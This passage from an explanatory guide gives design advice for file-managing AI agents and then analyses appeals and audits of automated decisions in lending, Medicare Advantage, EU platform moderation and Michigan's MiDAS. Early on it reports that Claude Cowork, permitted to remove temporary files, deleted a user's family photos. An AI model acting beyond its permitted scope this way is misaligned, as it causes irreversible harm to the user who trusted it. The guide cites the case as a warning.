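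A user tells an agent, "Move the final report into Archive," but two subfolders each contain a file named final_report.pdf. The agent compares the files and finds that one has an extra chapter. It then asks which one the user means and mentions the difference. It doesn't ask whether it may move the file, because the user has already told it to.

**"I need 20 gigabytes. Get rid of whatever I don't need."** Rule 2 would let the agent guess which files this means and start moving them, because "whatever I don't need" does not describe a kind of file. The designer should limit the rule to kinds of file the user has named, such as installers or videos from before 2020. The agent would then have to show the user the largest groups of files and ask which ones they no longer need before moving any.

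The agent also has to ask for permission, because moving files to the trash usually frees no space until someone empties it. Rule 6 matters most here. Nick Davidov had agreed to let Claude Cowork remove temporary Office files, but it deleted his family photos. A list taken directly from the computer would have shown thousands of images, whatever the agent believed they were.

The designer should then run these requests as real tasks on a copy of a folder, because models ask less often when they act than their judgments suggest. The designer should also pair each request with one that differs in a single respect, such as whether the drive has a trash, to check that the agent asks in one case and not in the other. Some pairs should test whether the agent responds to the actual risk or to alarming words, as Pochampally does with a request to "permanently delete" a disposable cache file and another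 to "remove" a thesis.

The designer should count unnecessary questions as well as missing ones, because an agent could avoid every unapproved deletion just by asking before every action. Even if no unapproved deletions occur in 60 runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6 percent, so the software block on permanent deletion should stay in place.

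## Giving affected people an appeal that works

An AI agent can ask its user before deleting a file, but a loan applicant usually learns of a refusal only after the lender has made it. The applicant's main chance to get a mistake corrected is therefore an appeal. An appeal helps only if the applicant learns of the decision, can tell what to dispute, reaches someone with the power to change it, and gets an answer while it is still useful.

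In the refused home loan described earlier, the lender's software misread a $48,000 income as $4,800, and the seller will wait 14 days. In a second example, a delivery app's fraud model mistakenly suspends a courier after several customers in one building report missing orders, which the courier had left at the reception desk.

### From the notice to the reviewer

The lender and the app first have to tell people what they have decided and how to appeal. A courier locked out of the app by a suspension won't see a message inside it, so the app should also send an email or a text. In Michigan, a computer system called MiDAS wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. According to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that the state's unemployment agency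 had failed to give people proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time.

The notice should also give reasons that the person can check. If the lender writes "annual income: $4,800," the applicant will spot the missing zero. "Insufficient income" would hide the mistake, because it could also describe a correct refusal. The courier needs the dates and addresses of the missing orders. The app can provide those without explaining how its model detects fraud, since that explanation would help dishonest couriers avoid detection.

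An appeal should be free and take a few minutes to file, and people who cannot use the website should have a phone number to call. The form should list the documents the lender already has, so the applicant sends only what is missing. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, describes an insurer that denied a patient's medication and asked for treatment records it had already received.

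Where possible, the decision should not take effect until the appeal is over. In a $55 million settlement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed not to recover benefits it says it overpaid until people have used up their appeal rights, according to the agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025).

The app could likewise let the courier keep working during the appeal. Suppose an honest courier loses $120 for each day of suspension, while a dishonest one who keeps working costs the app $60 a day in missing orders. Letting the courier work then costs less on average if the suspension has more than a one in three chance of being wrong. If the app requires a photo of each delivery and this cuts its loss to $15 a day, the threshold falls to one in nine. A lender cannot pay out a loan while it decides whether to grant it, but it can hold the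 interest rate and give the applicant a letter asking the seller for more time.

Someone who did not make the first decision should hear the appeal. At a bank, this could be a branch manager or an underwriter, a specialist who assesses the risk of loans. The branch manager can meet the applicant and look at the pay slips, but may not have the authority to change the result. The underwriter may have the authority but see only the file that contains the mistake. The branch manager could collect the evidence, and an underwriter who is new to the case could make the decision. Neither is automatically good at overruling a model, just as the recruiters and bail judges in the studies were not.

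An outside check may make internal reviewers more careful. Medicare Advantage insurers, which offer older and disabled Americans a private alternative to government-run Medicare, must send any appeal they reject to an independent reviewer. Medicaid's private plans, which cover people with low incomes, and ACA Marketplace plans, which people buy for themselves, have no such automatic review. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers overturned 67 percent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid and 43 percent on the Marketplace. The automatic review may explain part of this gap, but the programs also cover different people.

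### From fresh evidence to similar cases

The reviewer should accept evidence that was not considered the first time, such as the applicant's tax return or the reception desk's delivery log. An appeal that succeeds on new evidence does not prove that the first decision was careless. But if the same document is missing in many cases, the lender should ask for it on the application form.

Appeals should be decided while the original decision can still be reversed, so urgent cases need faster answers. In 2025, Medicare Advantage insurers had 72 hours to make initial decisions on urgent requests and 14 days on others. Even a successful appeal can take too long. The Inspector General describes a patient with endometrial cancer whose insurer approved a CT scan five weeks after the first request, even though that request had included enough evidence.

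Both companies also need a rule for appeals they don't decide in time. The app could restore the courier's account automatically. The lender cannot sensibly grant every loan whose appeal is overdue, so it should send overdue appeals to a senior underwriter the same day.

A successful appeal should put the person back where they would have been without the mistake, as far as possible. The app has to reactivate the account, pay the lost earnings, and remove the fraud flag so that one more complaint doesn't trigger another suspension. The lender has to grant the loan, or compensate the applicant if someone else has bought the house. It also has to correct the income figure everywhere it has sent it.

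The reviewer should then find out what caused the mistake and who else it affected. When the Inspector General asked one insurer about an unpaid $108 claim, the insurer found that its software had chosen the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider. The same fault may have affected 163 other claims. A lender that finds one misread income should likewise search for other applications where the income on the form and in its records differ by a factor of ten.

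### How many mistakes appeals correct

Suppose the lender refuses 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 10 percent of the wrongly refused people appeal and 80 percent of those win, the lender corrects 80 mistakes and leaves 920 in place. In the terms of the earlier formula, d is 0.08 at most, and lower if some of the 80 win too late. The lender could improve this in several ways:

| Change | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes remaining |
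|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 920 |
| Every wrongly refused person who appeals wins | 100 | 900 |
| 30 percent appeal instead of 10 percent | 240 | 760 |
| The lender traces 30 of the 80 wins to a fault behind 300 of the mistakes and corrects them all | 350 | 650 |

Perfect reviewers would correct decisions for only 20 more people, because 900 never reach a reviewer. Better notices, a simpler appeal form, and finding everyone affected by the same fault can each help more people than that.

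If nobody else appeals, the lender will see 100 appeals and an overturn rate of 80 percent. Only 9 percent of the refusals that nobody appealed are wrong (900 of 9,900), so the lender would be mistaken to conclude from the overturn rate that most of its refusals are wrong. People who know that the lender has made a mistake have more reason to appeal than people who know that it has not. The overturn rate also depends on how many people appeal without good grounds. If 900 rightly refused people also appealed and lost, the rate would fall to 8 percent, although the lender's refusals would be no better.

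A small number of appeals isn't reassuring either. If the lender makes its form longer and half as many wrongly refused people appeal, it will correct 40 mistakes instead of 80. Its managers will see fewer complaints, while 960 people remain wrongly refused.

### Denials in Medicare Advantage

Health insurance has some of the best data on appeals. Medicare Advantage insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 percent, in full or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers overturned 80.7 percent of the denials appealed, at least in part. Insurers therefore overturned about 380,000 denials, while about 3.6 million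 were never appealed.

The 67 percent overturn rate for 2025 covers only non-urgent requests to six large insurers, so it does not prove that the rate has fallen. The latest figure for the share appealed is still from 2024 because insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received.

These figures combine decisions by staff, by software and by staff using software, and KFF's data do not separate the three, so none of the figures measures the accuracy of algorithms. Many of the mistakes the Inspector General found happened because people overlooked a document or insurers applied stricter medical criteria than Medicare's.

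Overturn rates also vary by type of care. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. People appealed 18 percent of the denials, and insurers overturned 95 percent of those appealed. A companion report, which the American Hospital Association summarizes, found overturn rates of 43 percent for inpatient rehabilitation and 36 percent for long-term care hospitals.

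Measuring how often denials are wrong requires checking those that nobody appealed. For its 2022 report, the Inspector General randomly sampled 250 of the prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Experts in Medicare's rules checked the files, and doctors judged whether the care was necessary where the rules depended on it. An estimated 13 percent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. According to KFF, insurers overturned more than 80 percent of appealed denials in 2019, about six times the audit's error rate.

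Some of this difference comes from appeals that succeed on new documents, since the audit judged each denial on the insurer's own file. The audit may also have missed some mistakes, because three doctors had to agree that a service was medically necessary, but one doctor could decide alone that it was not. Still, the audit would have to have missed a great many mistakes for its 13 percent to rise anywhere near 80.

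Insurers had reversed only about a quarter of the mistaken denials within three months. Another 3.6 million denials in 2024 were never appealed. If those were wrong as often as the appealed ones, insurers should have approved about 2.9 million of the requests. At the audit's rate, the number would be under 500,000, which is still more than the number of denials overturned on appeal.

### Complaints about online platforms

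Under the EU's Digital Services Act, people can complain to a platform about its decision to remove a post, leave one up or suspend an account. If that fails, they can take the dispute to an independent body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures and that the platforms reversed 30 percent of them.

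Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms that disclosed outcomes reversed their decisions, at least in part, in 39 percent of 45.3 million complaints. The rate was 9.6 percent for YouTube, 46.2 percent for TikTok and 93.5 percent for the online shop SHEIN. Platforms define a complaint differently and take down different things, so the rates do not show which platforms make more accurate decisions.

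An appeal's success may also depend on what the user wants. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026) cites a test in which the German organization HateAid reported illegal content and complained when platforms refused to act. Its complaints succeeded 24 percent of the time in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025.

Very few users take a dispute to an independent body. Maynard's figures show about one such dispute for every 3,000 complaints to a platform. Platforms lost 85.5 percent of the disputes that these bodies decided, but Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) suggests that many of those losses may have been defaults. The Centre, one of these bodies, ruled against platforms in 88 percent of its decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, mostly by default because the platform had not sent the disputed content. When it could review the content, it ruled against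 them 59 percent of the time.

People with suspended accounts, like the courier, fared worst. The Appeals Centre accepted more than 5,000 disputes about suspensions but was able to review the content in fewer than 150, and it overturned the suspension in 35 percent of those. In the other cases it could only issue default decisions, which do not bind the platform. Its decisions of all kinds took 65 days on average. A courier who earned $120 a day, five days a week, would lose more than $5,500 in that time.

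### Michigan's false fraud findings

MiDAS shows how much harm can build up when people don't appeal. From October 2013 to August 2015, the period Michigan later reviewed, the system searched unemployment claims for signs of fraud, and the state often imposed penalties without anyone checking the result. After a first review of 22,427 findings, the agency overturned 93 percent of them (FOX 17, 2016).

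A larger review found a lower error rate than that figure, which is often quoted as the system's error rate. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the state reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reversed 43,928 of them, or about 70 percent. It reversed 85 percent of the findings that the computer had made alone and 44 percent of those that an investigator had also handled.

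People could still owe money after a finding was reversed. In most of these cases, the agency said, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, the agency had relied on an employer's quarterly report and counted wages that the person had not earned during the weeks they claimed benefits. A reviewer who noticed this error in one appeal could have searched for it in thousands of other files.

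Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases from this period, about 7 percent of the total. People who appealed usually won. Open Minds reports that the state auditor found fraud upheld in only 8 percent of appeals. But the overturn rate alone doesn't show whether the unappealed decisions were correct. Medicare appeals had a similarly high success rate, yet most of Medicare's unappealed denials were probably correct, while most of Michigan's unappealed findings were wrong.

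The state began refunding $20.8 million in 2017, up to four years after the first findings. In February 2019, about 500 people had still not claimed their refunds (Michigan Governor's Office, *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019). Compensation for the wider harm took longer, and a court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement only in January 2024, nearly nine years after the lawsuit began. Payments were due early that year, and only about 3,200 people shared the settlement (Bridge Michigan, 2024).

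By then, refunds could not repair much of the harm. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost homes to foreclosure, went bankrupt and were still failing credit checks years later. The first refunds also left out late fees and court costs, according to state legislators quoted in *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (MIRS News Service, 2017).

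Australia has been slow to compensate people for a similar failure. Between 2016 and 2019, its Robodebt program pursued hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients for false debts, and a government inquiry found that it caused several suicides, according to Reuters' *Australia agrees to record $309m payout* (2025). The government had already refunded the debts, but a court did not approve a further A$475 million in compensation until June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who choose an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028.

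### Who appeals and who does not

People are more likely to appeal if they understand the notice, have time, and know someone who can help. A patient's doctor can file a Medicare appeal, while a courier usually has to appeal alone, perhaps in a second language. Some people don't appeal because they no longer need the decision changed. A loan applicant may have borrowed from another lender at a higher rate, and a courier may have moved to another app.

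These differences can make a system less fair even if every appeal gets a fair hearing. Suppose the lender has wrongly refused 500 people in each of two groups. In one group 15 percent appeal and in the other 5 percent, and 80 percent of appeals succeed in both. The lender then corrects 60 mistakes in the first group and 20 in the second, leaving 440 and 480 uncorrected.

Help with appeals can narrow the gap. Michigan now offers plain-language instructions, online coaching on how to appeal, and free advocates. An organization can also reopen cases without waiting for a request, as Michigan eventually did. This is the best remedy when the organization can find the mistake in its own records.

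An easier appeal will also attract people with weak or dishonest claims. Some applicants will send altered pay slips, and a courier who did steal orders has reason to deny it. Platforms can suspend users who repeatedly file plainly unfounded complaints, and Maynard counted 1.65 million such suspensions in half a year, nearly all of them on YouTube. YouTube also reversed fewer decisions in response to complaints than most platforms did. It may get more bad complaints than the others, or it may be rejecting good ones and then suspending the people who made them.

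The lender can estimate how much gaming it can tolerate. Suppose 10 percent of all refused applicants appeal, made up of 900 rightly refused people and the 100 wrongly refused ones. At $40 each, 1,000 reviews cost $40,000. Correcting 80 mistakes that each do $3,000 of harm prevents $240,000 of harm. If every bad loan also costs $3,000, the appeals are worthwhile as long as reviewers wrongly approve fewer than about 67 of the 900, or 7 percent.

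The lender should therefore focus on checking evidence, for example by confirming an income directly with the employer. A fee or a long form would deter honest applicants too, probably the poorest first. If weak appeals still cause long waits, as in the earlier queue example, the lender can first handle the appeals that point to a factual error it can check.

### Auditing decisions that nobody appealed

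A random audit lets the lender estimate how many of its refusals are wrong, which the 100 appeals can't do because they depend on who complains. The lender picks 400 of its 10,000 refusals at random and has experienced underwriters decide them again, without seeing the model's score or knowing whether the applicant appealed. At $40 each, the reviews cost $16,000. If the underwriters find 40 mistakes, the error rate is plausibly between 7 and 13 percent, or 700 to 1,300 wrong refusals in total.

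The audit corrects only 40 refusals directly, so it cannot replace appeals. It is more useful for finding faults that affect many people, which the lender can then correct for everyone. The lender should draw extra cases from small groups of applicants, because a sample of 400 might include only 10 people from a group that makes up 2.5 percent of the total. It must then weight the results so these groups do not count too heavily in the overall rate.

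An auditor who reads only the file will miss some mistakes. The courier's file contains customer complaints but does not mention the reception desk, so an auditor would probably uphold the suspension. The company running the app should contact some of the people in its audit sample and ask for their side. It also has to keep the evidence for each suspension, or auditors and appeal reviewers will have nothing to examine. For loans, an audit also cannot show whether refused applicants would have repaid. Finding that out requires the trial loans described earlier.

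Even regulators that examine individual decisions may not estimate how many are wrong. The US agency that runs Medicare reviews a sample of insurers' denials each year but, according to the Inspector General's 2022 report, does not calculate a rate of inappropriate denials.

### What to publish

An organization should publish at least four measures:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead on its own |
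|---|---|---|
| Appeal rate | Appeals divided by all refusals or suspensions | It is low when decisions are good and also when notices are poor |
| Overturn rate | Successful appeals divided by decided appeals | It changes with the kind of people who appeal |
| Time to remedy | Days from the original decision until the person has the loan, account or money | An average can hide cases that came too late to help |
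| Errors found by random audit | Mistakes divided by decisions in the sample | It misses facts that are not in the file |

Each percentage should be published with the counts behind it. KFF points out that an insurer that reports approving 0 percent of appeals may have rejected them all or received none. Default decisions should be reported separately, as they are in the Appeals Centre's report, and so should partial reversals. Along with the time to remedy, the lender should state how many people got their loan before they needed the money.

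With all four measures, an outsider can check how well the appeals process works. In the lender's case, an audit error rate of 10 percent implies about 1,000 wrong refusals. Applicants appealed 1 percent of all refusals and won 80 percent of those appeals, so the lender corrected 80 of the wrong refusals.
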